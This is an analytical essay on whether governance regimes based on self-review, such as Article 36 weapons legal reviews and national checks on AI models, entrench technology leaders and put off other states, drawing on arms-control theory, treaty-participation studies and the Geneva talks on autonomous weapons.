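# Do governance mechanisms built on self-review entrench technology leaders and alienate other states?

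## What is self-review, and why might it put other states off?

Self-review is a check in which the holder of a capability judges its own conduct against a rule, and no outside party can confirm the result. Governments rely on it heavily when they try to control powerful technologies. Armies review the legality of their own new weapons, companies test their own artificial intelligence (AI) models, and a few governments run the institutes that evaluate those models. Self-review is practical because the holder knows the technology best and usually has secrets to protect. The objection is that the holder has a stake in the result it is judging.

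Critics draw two larger conclusions from that objection. The first is that self-review alienates other states, because a regime designed this way makes them less willing to join, ratify, fund or extend it. The second is that self-review entrenches the technology leaders (the states that hold the capability or host the companies that do) by prolonging or increasing their advantage. One effect can occur without the other. For example, a state that neither holds the technology nor hosts its main developers might willingly sign an arrangement that shuts it out for decades.

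An Article 36 review is a nearly pure case of self-review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, obliges each party to determine whether a new weapon would break international law. The state's own lawyers conduct the review, and the state need not disclose the result. In peer review, participants examine one another under the same procedure. World Trade Organization members do this when they meet as the Trade Policy Review Body and question each member in turn about its trade policy. In external verification, a body independent of the party being checked has access to evidence and does the checking. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do this when they visit nuclear sites to confirm that material stays in peaceful use, in inspections the agency calls safeguards.

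Whether some arrangements count as self-review depends on who is judging. When a government institute tests a model built by a company in its own country, the review is external to the company, but a foreign government sees a technology leader reviewing itself.

Evidence on the two charges comes from three arenas. The first is weapons law, where the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, and a Group of Governmental Experts drafts their text. The second is nonproliferation, which has the longest record. Its nuclear, chemical and biological treaties can be compared because they differ in who inspects whom. The third and newest is the AI summits, which governments have held since 2023. They deal with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

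### The claim, link by link

The claim that self-review alienates other states has four steps: the technology leaders review themselves; other states cannot confirm the result; those states judge the regime unfair or useless; and they then stay out, refuse further duties or build rival forums. Any step could be false even if the others are true, so each needs its own evidence.

The rules mostly show whether technology leaders check themselves, because they set out who runs the check, who sees the evidence and who may publish a bad result. Practice matters too, since failing to carry out a required review is a different problem from carrying out one that nobody else can see. If an independent body had access to the evidence, the leaders would no longer be the only ones checking themselves, and the argument that self-review puts other states off would not apply.

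Other states may still be able to confirm the result of a self-review, because satellites, spies, journalists and the holder's own publications all let information out. Empty or uninformative reports to a treaty body would support the claim that they cannot. If outsiders have caught a violation, or satisfied themselves that none happened, that claim fails and the arrangement falls outside the strict definition of self-review.

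The main evidence that states judge a regime unfair or useless is their speeches, working papers and votes, but these take governments little effort to produce. Some states without the technology may like self-review because it also keeps inspectors away from their own armies and firms. If these states defend self-review in negotiations, the claim that it alienates other states is wrong about them.

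States' behaviour is the strongest evidence of whether self-review puts them off, though some actions reveal more than others. A signature shows that a government accepts a text. Ratification binds it in law, and regular reporting shows whether it keeps its promises. Votes and funding show whether it wants the regime to grow, while founding a new forum shows that states are discontented enough to commit staff and money to it. The claim that self-review alienates states gains support if those without the technology ratify a self-reviewed regime less often, or later, than a comparable regime with external verification, and more so if the gap closes once negotiators strengthen the check. It loses support if the states that complain most ratify anyway.

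### Why a state might mind who does the checking

*Fairness in International Law and Institutions*, by the international lawyer Thomas Franck, gives the fullest account of why procedure should matter to states. International law has few means of compulsion, so it depends on voluntary compliance. Franck argues that states comply more readily when they see a rule as legitimate, meaning that lawmakers made it, and officials apply it, by "right process". He identifies four properties that make a rule look legitimate. Determinacy is clarity of text. Symbolic validation is the outward mark of authority, such as ritual or long pedigree. Coherence means that the rule treats like cases alike and fits the principles behind other rules. Adherence means that the rule rests on the community's procedures for making and interpreting law.

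Franck treats fairness as a combination of legitimacy and distributive justice, but keeps the two distinct. Distributive justice concerns who ends up with what. This distinction helps sort complaints about self-review. An independent inspectorate would resolve a diplomat's objection that nobody should judge their own weapons, because that objection is about process. It would not resolve the objection that a few rich countries will keep the technology for themselves, which is about distribution.

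Self-review does better on coherence than one might expect. A rule under which every state reviews its own weapons treats all states alike on paper, even if only some have much to review. A rule under which some states admit inspectors while others check themselves is harder to defend, because it needs a principle to justify the difference. Franck allows for principled exceptions. Trade law forbids favouritism between trading partners, yet it lets rich countries give the poorest ones preferential access. He finds this coherent because the exception serves the rule's purpose and makes a distinction that other rules also make. Forgiving the debts only of countries whose names begin with A to M would be incoherent because it would do neither.

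Franck also describes a case in which a self-judging clause did not protect a powerful state. When the United States accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, it excluded domestic matters "as determined by the United States", an exception known as the Connally reservation. Nicaragua sued in the 1980s over American conduct that included the mining of its harbours. American lawyers could have declared the matter domestic, and in Franck's view that would have ended the case. They chose other defences, all of which left the decision to the Court, and the United States lost on jurisdiction and then on the merits. Franck argues that the word "domestic" was too clear for any lawyer to make that argument seriously to fifteen judges. So self-review may restrain its holder when the rule is clear. But the facts in this case were public, and when a claim concerns a secret weapon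 or an unreleased model, outsiders lack the information to recognise that it is absurd.

Franck's account is weakest in its evidence that legitimacy influences what states do. He starts from a study of why individuals in American communities obey the law, then argues from cases. He also concedes that old rules still exert a strong pull toward compliance even when they are unjust, so a long-lived treaty may keep its members for reasons that have little to do with how good its checks are.

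### Why leaders refuse inspection

Leaders need no bad motive to keep inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model two states, one that might arm and one that watches it. The watcher offers a better settlement in return for restraint, and the other state decides whether to cheat in secret. A deal without inspections holds only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

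Here τ is the chance that the watcher detects secret arming in a given period, λ the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in that period, and k the cost of the attempt. W is what the cheater can expect once armed, V what it gets if the deal collapses, S the waste both sides avoid by keeping the deal, and δ the weight they put on the next period. The left side is the reward the cheater stands to lose, multiplied by the chance of detection. The right side is the net gain from cheating. If a state can arm quickly, or the weapon would be decisive, the watcher needs a higher τ.

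Satellites and spies sometimes provide enough detection by themselves. When they don't, the arming state has to admit inspectors, who then see more than what they came to count. If they see too much, the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. No deal is possible if adequate detection requires that much access. In the model, a workable level of inspection always exists when inspections reveal nothing of military use.

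Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their starkest example. Its government had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow it. The obstruction kept Washington from believing the programmes had ended. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections for fear of exposing its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them. The great powers did limit large warships, since each could count the others' ships through espionage.

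The model has only two players, so it does not cover how other states would react. A leader's unverified promise may be enough for another leader with satellites and a large intelligence service, but a state with neither may be unable to judge it. If so, self-review could satisfy the great powers while leaving other states unsure whether those powers are complying. This is an inference from the model, which Coe and Vaynman did not build to study small states, but it offers an explanation for alienation that does not depend on resentment.

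Monitoring is even harder for technologies with civilian uses, because the watcher has to tell permitted activity from cheating. For this reason, Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar impact. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) adds that states hesitate to restrict civilian uses that they value. The choice between intrusive verification and minimal transparency doesn't depend only on the technology, however. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), traces it partly to domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, according to the New Books Network's summary.

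### Why a weak check might attract members

A large literature on "soft law" suggests the opposite, that a regime that demands little should be easier to join. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) takes its definition from the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who grade international rules by how binding and precise they are, and by how far they delegate interpretation and enforcement to a third party. A rule is softer if it is weak on any of the three. Self-review is weak on delegation, so a rule can be fully binding, as Article 36 is for the parties to its treaty, and still leave the holder to check itself.

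Soft rules are easier for states to negotiate, require them to give up less sovereignty and let them adjust as they learn. Abbott and Snidal see soft law as sometimes a stepping stone to harder rules and often preferable in its own right. On this view, states that would refuse a strict treaty may join a self-reviewed regime.

Other scholars are more critical of this informality. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, argues that informal bodies often exist because they let officials in powerful states keep their autonomy. Randall Stone, quoted in Koremenos (2014), holds that informal governance exists mainly to serve powerful states and that formal rules generally protect weaker ones. Resolving the disagreement depends on knowing what weaker states would have chosen if a binding rule had been available, so their own treaty proposals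 count as evidence. Shaffer and Pollack describe weaker states moving negotiations to friendlier forums or writing rival soft law to undercut rules they dislike, although powerful states can respond by negotiating with them one at a time.

Even a treaty that every state joins may change very little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, measure a treaty's depth by how far states' behaviour departs from what it would have been without the treaty. They argue that states comply with most treaties because they choose treaties that demand little. For example, the second Strategic Arms Limitation treaty (SALT II) allowed the superpowers' nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent, roughly what both sides already planned. Deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. In the tariff game that Downs and colleagues use as an illustration,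 two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, while even permanent punishment sustains a cut of only about 37 percent.

Their argument is more about enforcement than inspection, but it suggests that a self-reviewed regime with a hundred members may be popular because it changes nothing, so the number of signatories can be a misleading measure of its success.

Evidence is mixed on whether tougher treaty designs deter states from joining. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) examined 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. Precise numerical targets were associated with 30 percent fewer ratifications, while monitoring and enforcement provisions made no statistically detectable difference. Assistance to developing countries was associated with a 648 percent increase, but such a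 large figure calls for caution, since negotiators may well put aid into the treaties they most want everyone to join. Spilker and Koubi, however, studied 162 countries and 220 environmental agreements and found that states were less likely to ratify treaties the researchers classed as "hard".

Neither study settles the matter for weapons or AI. Bernauer and colleagues recorded only whether a treaty had any monitoring provision, and they admit that most of these may be nominal. Environmental inspections also rarely expose military secrets.

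### An invented example

A small calculation shows how these theories pull against one another. The numbers are made up. Suppose that a state without the technology joins a regime if

s + d·q·b > c

where b is the value to it of the leader's restraint, q the chance that the check produces that restraint, d the share of the benefit that depends on this state's joining, s the side benefits of membership (aid, training, a seat at the table) and c the cost of joining. Set b = 100, d = 0.1 and c = 5.

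| Regime | s | Calculation | Total | Does the state join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review, q = 0.2 | 1 | 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 | 3 | No |
| Inspection, q = 0.8 | 1 | 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 100 | 9 | Yes |
| Inspection that the leader accepts with chance 0.3 | 1 | 1 + 0.3 × 8 | 3.4 | No |
| Self-review with more side benefits | 4 | 4 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 | 6 | Yes |

Inspection looks far better until we account for the leader's likely refusal. With these numbers, the state prefers to join only if the chance that the leader accepts inspectors is above one half. The total of 3.4 assumes that a refusal leaves no check at all. If the parties fall back on self-review, the total rises to 4.8, still slightly too low for the state to join. A negotiator who wants members might reasonably focus on aid instead, which fits what Bernauer and colleagues found.

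The formula also shows a weakness in the alienation claim. For a very small state, d may be close to zero, because the leader will behave the same way whether or not that state joins. With d = 0.01 and a perfect check, the total is only 2. Such a state decides almost entirely on s and c, so better inspection hardly affects its decision unless it objects to the unfairness for its own sake. Franck's kind of objection would enter the formula as a higher cost. If endorsing a self-serving rule adds 2 to the state's costs at home, the regime with generous side benefits also falls short, at 6 against 7.

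A state will sign a declaration that costs only 0.5 to sign even when q is zero. This is a small example of the shallow agreements Downs and colleagues describe.

The q in the formula is the joining state's estimate, and it may be wrong. If a leader restrains itself scrupulously but in private, the joining state will still put q at 0.2.

### Other reasons for staying out

States decline to join things for many reasons unconnected with who does the checking, and five of them need ruling out in every case.

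Alliances are the first other influence to account for, since a government may vote with its protector regardless of the text. The useful cases are those in which the check changed but the alliance did not, or in which allies of the same leader split. In a regional rivalry, a state stays out because its neighbour does, often says so, and reconsiders when the neighbour changes position. The state's decision should not depend on how the check is designed.

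Cost is harder to separate, because a strong check often costs more to host than a weak one. If aid persuades a state to join while the check stays the same, cost was probably the obstacle, though the aid might also have led the state to drop a real objection. Domestic procedure may also keep a state out. Spilker and Koubi found ratification less likely where a legislature must approve by a supermajority, a requirement unrelated to how a treaty treats its members.

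Many governments also have very few people to send to meetings. Bernauer and colleagues note that small and economically weak states often lack the expertise and money to deal with complex agreements. A ministry with a handful of treaty lawyers will miss meetings, file no reports and ratify late, which looks just like protest to outsiders. If the same state is equally absent from regimes with external verification, and from undemanding ones that nobody resents, the cause is more likely a lack of capacity than protest.

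General distrust is the hardest rival explanation to separate from alienation over self-review, because governments make the same speeches in both cases. A government that distrusts the leading powers will denounce their self-review, and it may also denounce an international inspectorate if it thinks those powers control it. Iraq refused access to outside inspectors, so it was hardly objecting to self-review. A state is evidence that self-review alienates others only if it rejects the leaders' own assurances but would accept a credible outside check on them.

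## How do weapons legal reviews work, and which states can carry them out?

When governments drafted Additional Protocol I in the 1970s, some proposed a special international body to judge whether new weapons were lawful. The idea won little support, and the drafters instead adopted Article 36, which introduced self-review of weapons at treaty level (Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja, *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*, Lieber Institute, 2025).

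Article 36 requires a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether its use would be illegal in some or all circumstances. A "means" is equipment that contributes directly to attacks without being a weapon, such as a system that picks out targets. A "method" is a way of fighting, such as sending drones in swarms. The article lets each state decide who carries out the review and how.

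### Who has to review

More than 170 states are party to Additional Protocol I. The United States and Israel are not, but both review their weapons. The American policy dates from 1974, three years before the Protocol was adopted, and the United States has since included legal reviews in a voluntary declaration on military AI.

Lawyers disagree about whether non-parties have a duty to review under customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states regardless of which treaties they have joined. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, sets out the case for such a duty. Courts have sometimes inferred custom from a very widely ratified treaty, especially when earlier treaties contained the same rule, and Buchan finds an earlier version of the review duty in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. That precedent looks weak because the declaration's parties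 reserved the right to reach an understanding with one another about future weapons, which is closer to negotiation than to a private legal opinion.

The case against a customary duty to review weapons rests on what states do. Few parties to the Protocol are known to conduct reviews. Non-parties' behaviour carries particular weight, because a party that reviews may only be obeying the treaty. The two non-parties known to conduct reviews, the United States and Israel, do not accept a customary duty. The United States says that it reviews as a matter of policy and that Article 36 does not reflect custom. Israel praises reviews without calling them obligatory.

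The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006), argues that every state must find out whether its weapons are illegal, because no state may use illegal weapons. Buchan derives a narrower duty from the general obligation to "respect and ensure respect" for humanitarian law. Under this duty, a state must check a weapon against that body of law before fielding it. Article 36 goes further, requiring review from the research stage and against all the international law that binds the state. A legal duty would matter if the US government lost interest in reviews, because the Pentagon can cancel its own policy.

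### A review from start to finish

A review usually begins when an official reports a weapon. In Belgium the person in charge of a weapons programme must notify the defence ministry's legal department, and in the Netherlands the service that wants the weapon files a request. The ICRC advises states that make weapons to review them at the design stage, again during development, and in any case before signing a production contract. A weapon counts as new if it is new to that state, so a decades-old rifle needs a review the first time an army buys it. A weapon also needs another review if a modification alters its function or if the state joins a treaty that may affect its legality.

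States have some say over what they review. Britain and Germany hold that the Protocol's rules do not cover nuclear weapons, so Britain's nuclear arsenal falls outside its reviews. American policy requires reviews of weapons and weapon systems, but not of methods of warfare.

The reviewer may be a committee or one official. Belgium's commission has six permanent members, all from the defence ministry, including a military doctor and a legal adviser, who chairs it. Reviewers first ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one does for blinding lasers. They then apply the general rules, under which a weapon fails if it by nature causes suffering that serves no military purpose, if nobody can aim it at a specific military target or limit its effects, or if its users should expect it to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. Reviewers judge the weapon's normal,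 expected use and need not consider every possible misuse.

Some lawyers would add a test based on the Martens clause, a treaty passage that invokes "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Machines that choose human targets would be hard to approve if a weapon could fail on this ground alone. Buchan thinks state practice does not support such a test and treats the clause as a guide to interpreting other rules.

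Reviewers consider evidence of a weapon's accuracy, its failure rate, the area it affects, the expected size of wounds and the likely death rate among victims. Much of this evidence comes from the manufacturer, though reviewers can order more tests. They may then reject the weapon, approve it, or approve it with conditions that go into the operating instructions. In one of Buchan's examples, a reviewer permits the use of an autonomous incendiary weapon against empty vehicles and buildings but not against people.

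### Three national procedures

The *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes review procedures in nine countries, based on governments' answers to a questionnaire. All nine are Western, but their procedures differ a good deal.

| | Netherlands | Sweden | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| In place since | 1978 | 1974 | 1974 |
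| Who reviews | A defence ministry working group, then a commission chaired by the Chief of Defence | An independent delegation whose members the government chooses | Authorised lawyers, under rules that each military department sets |
| Force of the finding | The minister decides, and the decision binds the armed forces | Advisory, and the requesting agency can appeal to the government | The Pentagon may not buy a weapon until it meets the legal requirements |
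| Who can see the record | Officials who need to know | Anyone, for unclassified documents | Generally the office that produced it, since the records are classified |

The Dutch commission has approved very few weapons or ammunition types without conditions. That suggests it does more than rubber-stamp requests, although nobody outside government can see the conditions. Sweden's delegation comes closest to an independent body, but its experts on arms technology come from the state's procurement and defence research agencies, and it completes only two or three reviews a year.

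The United States has no single procedure for weapons reviews, and a lawyer acting alone generally cannot impose limits on a weapon's use. When Boulanin and Verbruggen wrote, certain autonomous weapons also needed policy approval from three senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding. All three worked for the department that wanted the weapon, so the extra scrutiny did not come from outside it.

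### How many states review their weapons

The most recent figure for states known to review weapons is "fewer than 20", which Buchan takes from a 2019 article in The Strategist, *Keeping up with conflict*, without listing the states. The figure depends heavily on disclosure. In 2006 the ICRC could name six states that had handed over the documents setting up their procedures, and two more, France and Britain, that said they carried out reviews but kept their instructions private. Such a list would omit a state that reviews weapons quietly and include one that has a good procedure on paper but rarely uses it.

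The ICRC, SIPRI and Buchan together name thirteen states: Australia, Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. Nine are in Europe, and none is in Africa or Latin America. Eleven belong to the Protocol, about 6 percent of its parties. Even if the true number were nineteen, and all were parties, the share would be only 11 percent. Most parties to the Protocol are therefore probably not complying with Article 36, since almost all armies acquire a new weapon at some point.

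The states known to conduct reviews don't closely match those with advanced military technology either. In ICRC's *Australia: New technologies and implications for states*, an account of a regional seminar, the legal adviser Georgia Hinds named only Australia and New Zealand as known reviewers in the Asia-Pacific, though participants from China and Japan also attended.

### What autonomy adds

A traditional review establishes whether soldiers could use a weapon lawfully. Commanders are responsible for using it lawfully, and they apply three rules in each attack. Distinction requires them to aim only at military targets, and proportionality forbids civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military gain. The rule of precautions requires them to do what is feasible to reduce civilian harm. When software selects the target, it takes over some of this work, so reviewers have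 to test whether it can do so within the rules.

Damian Copeland, a colonel in the Australian Defence Force, calls this extra step a "functional review" in the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024). Reviewers identify which targeting rules apply to a software function and what standard it must meet. They obtain performance data and run realistic scenarios that vary the terrain, weather and tactical situation, then decide how much human control the weapon needs. The same system may pass in one setting and fail in another. Australia has added the step to its guide for reviewers, and in early 2024 it planned to test the process over the following 12 to 24 months.

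Good test results are weaker evidence for this kind of software than for an artillery shell. Developers often cannot explain why a neural network classifies an object as it does, so they may not know when it will stop working. An enemy can also disguise a school bus to look like a military vehicle. Goussac and Liivoja add that armies buy AI more like a service than a product, with frequent changes, and that the companies hold much of the performance data. Contracts and trade secrets can keep that data from the reviewers.

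Frequent changes to a weapon make it unclear when it counts as "new" again and needs another review. Buchan would require one only after a material change. For example, a program that passively defends a military network would need another review if engineers altered it to attack the intruder's network, but a drone made lighter to save fuel would not. Copeland favours monitoring legality throughout a weapon's service life. The US Army requires a new review when soldiers modify a weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or expected effects.

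In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough discuss a hard case in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks, the targeting software stops recognising them, and the army wants a fix within hours. McKee and Colclough see the single headquarters office that conducts the Army's reviews as a bottleneck. They suggest letting lawyers in the field carry out preliminary reviews, or giving regional commands the power to approve changes. Either would save time but move the reviewer closer to the unit that wants the update.

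### An invented drone

Suppose a drone uses a camera to find tanks. In tests it recognises 470 of 500 tanks and mistakes 5 of 500 civilian lorries for tanks. The reviewers approve it for use near the front, where they expect it to meet one lorry for every ten tanks. The enemy then covers its tanks with tyres, and the drone finds only 200 of 500 disguised tanks. Engineers retrain the software overnight. It now finds 450 of 500 disguised tanks, but it also mistakes 30 of 500 lorries for tanks, most of them carrying scrap.

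Missing tanks was only a military problem, but flagging lorries as tanks is a legal one, and its size depends on where the drone flies. Near the front, 100 tanks come with 10 lorries, so a 6 percent error rate produces less than one false target. On a supply road with 20 lorries for every tank, the same 100 tanks come with 2,000 lorries, and the drone flags about 120 of them while finding 90 tanks.

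The update has changed the drone's expected effects but not its intended use, and the engineers will learn this only if they test it on lorries again. If they measure only tank recognition, they will see a clear improvement and have no reason to ask a lawyer for a new review. A rule that requires a review only after a material change therefore works only if someone tests every update first.

To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent, testers need about 300 lorries in a row without a mistake, because 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times is about 0.05. Covering three kinds of terrain and three kinds of weather, by day and by night, means 18 settings, or 5,400 trials for each update. Simulation would make the trials cheaper, if the reviewers have a simulator they trust. Otherwise they can set conditions on the drone's use, such as keeping it near the front or requiring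 a person to confirm every target.

### Can outsiders check a review?

Outsiders can often find out how a state reviews its weapons, but rarely what it concluded. A state may keep its findings private. According to the ICRC, however, it must share its procedures with other parties to the Protocol, because Article 84 requires them to exchange the laws and regulations they adopt to apply the Protocol. In New Zealand and Sweden, the public can request some records.

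Accounts conflict on whether American weapons reviews are open to the public. The ICRC guide, citing a 2001 presentation by the US Army lawyer W. Hays Parks, states that most of the reports were unclassified and available on request. Boulanin and Verbruggen reported in 2017 that the records were classified. The rules may have tightened between 2001 and 2017, or Parks may have been describing different documents. Either way, a foreign government could not count on seeing the reports. Buchan notes that such secrecy makes people doubt whether states review weapons rigorously, or at all.

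Allies and customers can get some information about a state's weapons reviews. The Dutch commission never accepts a manufacturer's assurance that a weapon is legal, but it may rely on another government's review if that government will substantiate it or has a good record. The United States can share some information from a review when it exports a weapon. States that are neither customers nor close partners have no comparable access, and they have the most reason to doubt the result.

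Australia has tried to make practice more open through three expert meetings. Before the first, in Sydney in 2023, researchers went through ten years of written submissions to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. Participants then drew up 30 elements of possible good practice, as Lauren Sanders and Rosie Cavdarski describe in the Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024). They hoped for a broader range of states at the next meeting. Wolf, Sanders and colleagues report in *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024) that eight states attended. All of them except Singapore were already among the thirteen known reviewers. The third meeting, in Geneva in March 2025, again relied on governments volunteering to present their national practice, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*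 (2025).

These meetings fall short of peer review because governments describe their procedures but don't submit particular decisions for others to examine. Goussac and Liivoja still value openness about procedure as a way to build confidence, but they note that states have not agreed on a verification regime for military AI. A foreign lawyer can learn from a published procedure that a doctor sits on the review panel, but not whether the panel considered the doctor's advice.

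### Can poorer states conduct one?

Poorer states can, for the most part, review ordinary arms. Article 36 doesn't require a standing committee, and Buchan thinks a single official can do the job with enough legal knowledge and access to technical advice. New Zealand's procedure centres on one legal director, who draws on military specialists, published tests, suppliers and other states' reviews. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy teaches officials to conduct reviews in its course *Weapons Law and the Legal Review of Weapons 2025*. The campaign group Article 36, named after the provision, argued in 2016 that spreading reviews would require significant development of capacity around the world. For rifles and shells, though, that mostly means training a few lawyers. Japan is also missing from the list of known reviewers, which poverty can't explain.

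The claim is stronger for autonomous weapons. Even the Dutch commission sometimes lacks the capacity for specialist tests and asks the armed forces, the manufacturer or a scientific institute to run them. A small defence ministry that buys a targeting drone may have no test range, no simulator and no right to the training data, which leaves it little means of checking the supplier's figures.

An importing state can still refuse a weapon. According to the ICRC guide, a buyer must conduct its own review before signing and cannot simply rely on the opinion of the seller or another state. Britain reviews foreign equipment even when the country already using it has done so. A buyer may also plan to use a weapon in ways its maker never considered. The duty to review therefore gives the buyer a respectable reason to demand failure rates and test results, and to refuse the purchase if the seller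 withholds them. A ministry under pressure from a powerful supplier might welcome that reason. In the invented drone example, the buyer could insist on a contract that lets it hold back each software update until its own reviewers have seen the new error rates.

A state that reviews the weapons it imports gains some control over its own arsenal but none over the supplier's, and its bargaining power depends on having other suppliers. There is little evidence that importers use reviews to bargain or refuse weapons, and Boulanin and Verbruggen mention no purchase that a review stopped. But refusals may be hard to spot. Dutch officials warn the requesting service early when a finding looks negative, so that it can withdraw the request or propose another weapon, leaving no formal rejection on file.

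## How have states answered proposals to rely on national reviews for autonomous weapons?

Few governments in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons object to weapons reviews themselves. They disagree about whether national reviews are enough or states also need a treaty on which autonomous weapons armies may use and under what limits.

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts first met on autonomous weapons in 2017. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a running summary of the talks, lists the options that states have proposed, including clarifying existing duties and adopting no further legal measures. National reviews fit both options because they need no new law. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles. Principle (e) repeats the core of Article 36 but refers to each state's existing obligations, so it added no duty for states outside Additional Protocol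 I.

In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, UNODA, 2025). An instrument could be a treaty or a list of voluntary guidelines, so supporters and opponents of a treaty were able to draft together for three years without deciding which it would be.

### The case for relying on reviews

States that would rely on national reviews argue from existing law. At a September 2026 meeting to prepare the convention's Seventh Review Conference, Russia said that humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, that nobody had given a convincing reason for new restrictions, and that each state should decide what form human control takes, according to the United Nations transcript. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*,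 reported for Reuters that the United States wanted something closer to guidelines than a treaty because humanitarian law already governs how armies fight. Russia, India and Turkey supported the US position. If existing law is enough, states only need to apply it, and weapons reviews are how armies do that before any fighting starts.

This argument is incomplete. A reviewer may accept that the rule of distinction applies to a targeting drone but not know what error rate the rule allows or how much human supervision it requires. The United States conceded part of this at the September meeting, when it listed how existing rules apply to these weapons among the group's unfinished work.

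Reviews can also be introduced faster than a treaty. A defence ministry can start reviewing without anyone else's consent, whereas a new CCW protocol needs the agreement of all 128 parties and then ratification by each state that wants to be bound. The most recent protocol dates from 2003. Ukraine, where both sides in the war use drones heavily, argued in the group's final session that reviews matter most for technologies whose capabilities nobody fully understands, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript. Singapore warned that a treaty adopted too early would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out.

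Supporters also expect reviews to build trust once states share their practices. The Netherlands and Switzerland submitted a joint paper on review mechanisms in 2017, Australia described its own procedure in 2018, and Argentina proposed a questionnaire in 2019 so that states could compare their practices. Britain told the 2026 session that the most useful part of the draft clause on reviews was its encouragement of voluntary exchange, because this could build international confidence in the standards that states apply. The United States called such exchanges a confidence-building measure valuable in itself. India asked for a mandate for governments to discuss how they carry out the agreed rules at home.

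The argument about trust is the weakest of these, because exchanges of practice seldom cover decisions on particular weapons. Turkey put this limit on record just before the group adopted its final report, saying that nothing in the text should require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data.

### The objections

The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, gave the best-known reply. In a working paper that Venezuela submitted for the group and some other CCW parties, the Non-Aligned Movement (2022) argued that voluntary measures such as a political declaration, a code of conduct or a "national weapons review process" could not substitute for a legally binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations.

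The same sentence also covers confidence-building measures and a committee of experts, which might have looked at states' conduct from outside. The Movement was therefore hardly objecting to states judging themselves. It wanted binding rules, and would have found voluntary outside inspections just as inadequate. Elsewhere in the paper, it asked negotiators to consider "the technology gap amongst States", a complaint about who holds the weapons that better checks would not settle.

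In its *Proposal for an international legal instrument on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2023), Pakistan called national reviews "useful but not sufficient". It argued that other states cannot verify national measures and that the group should not "confer legitimacy" on them. It also argued that states would apply these measures unevenly, and that questions about compliance with humanitarian law, or about how that law should develop, "cannot be left to the sole prerogative of national authorities". Pakistan concluded that binding rules need provisions on compliance and verification, and it accepted voluntary transparency measures only as a supplement to such rules.

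Pakistan considers national reviews insufficient, but its own proposal contains little on verification. It would ban weapons that decide to use force without human control and limit the rest to military objects in places without civilians. States would have to set up an "effective oversight and redressal mechanism", which could consist of international measures, national ones or both. The proposal includes no inspectorate and no provisions on access to software or test data. Pakistan signed Additional Protocol I but never ratified it, so Article 36 does not require it to carry out national reviews.

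Other objectors worried more about uneven rules than unverifiable ones. Austria warned in September 2026 against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine the law. In the same debate, Bangladesh criticized the draft's measures for human control, which included limits on where and for how long a weapon could operate. It said phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" risked "turning essential safeguards into options" (United Nations, 2026). Canada interpreted the same measures as dependent on context and did not think states had to adopt all of them together.

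The Movement supports binding rules as a bloc, but its members disagree widely. Stop Killer Robots' *Support grows for new international law on killer robots* recounts that calls for such rules went from a minority position to that of most states during a single week of talks in 2017, largely because the Movement announced its support. But in September 2026 two members, India and Singapore, were reluctant. India wanted the group to go on deliberating, and Singapore doubted that the time was right for a treaty. Belarus, also a member, voted in October 2026 against a resolution that called for negotiations. Counting the whole bloc as treaty supporters therefore overstates support for a treaty.

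### Treaty supporters who want reviews

Many states that want a treaty also want it to require reviews. In the final session, Mozambique supported reviews, including new ones after engineers modify a system. So did Peru, which wanted to delete the words "as appropriate" from the clause in case anyone read them as a retreat from existing duties. Mexico said reviews were necessary to establish in advance the conditions under which a weapon would be lawful, and Panama called them essential. Brazil and Cuba told the September preparatory meeting what they regretted losing from the text, but neither mentioned reviews. Nor did South Africa, which concentrated on getting a mandate to negotiate.

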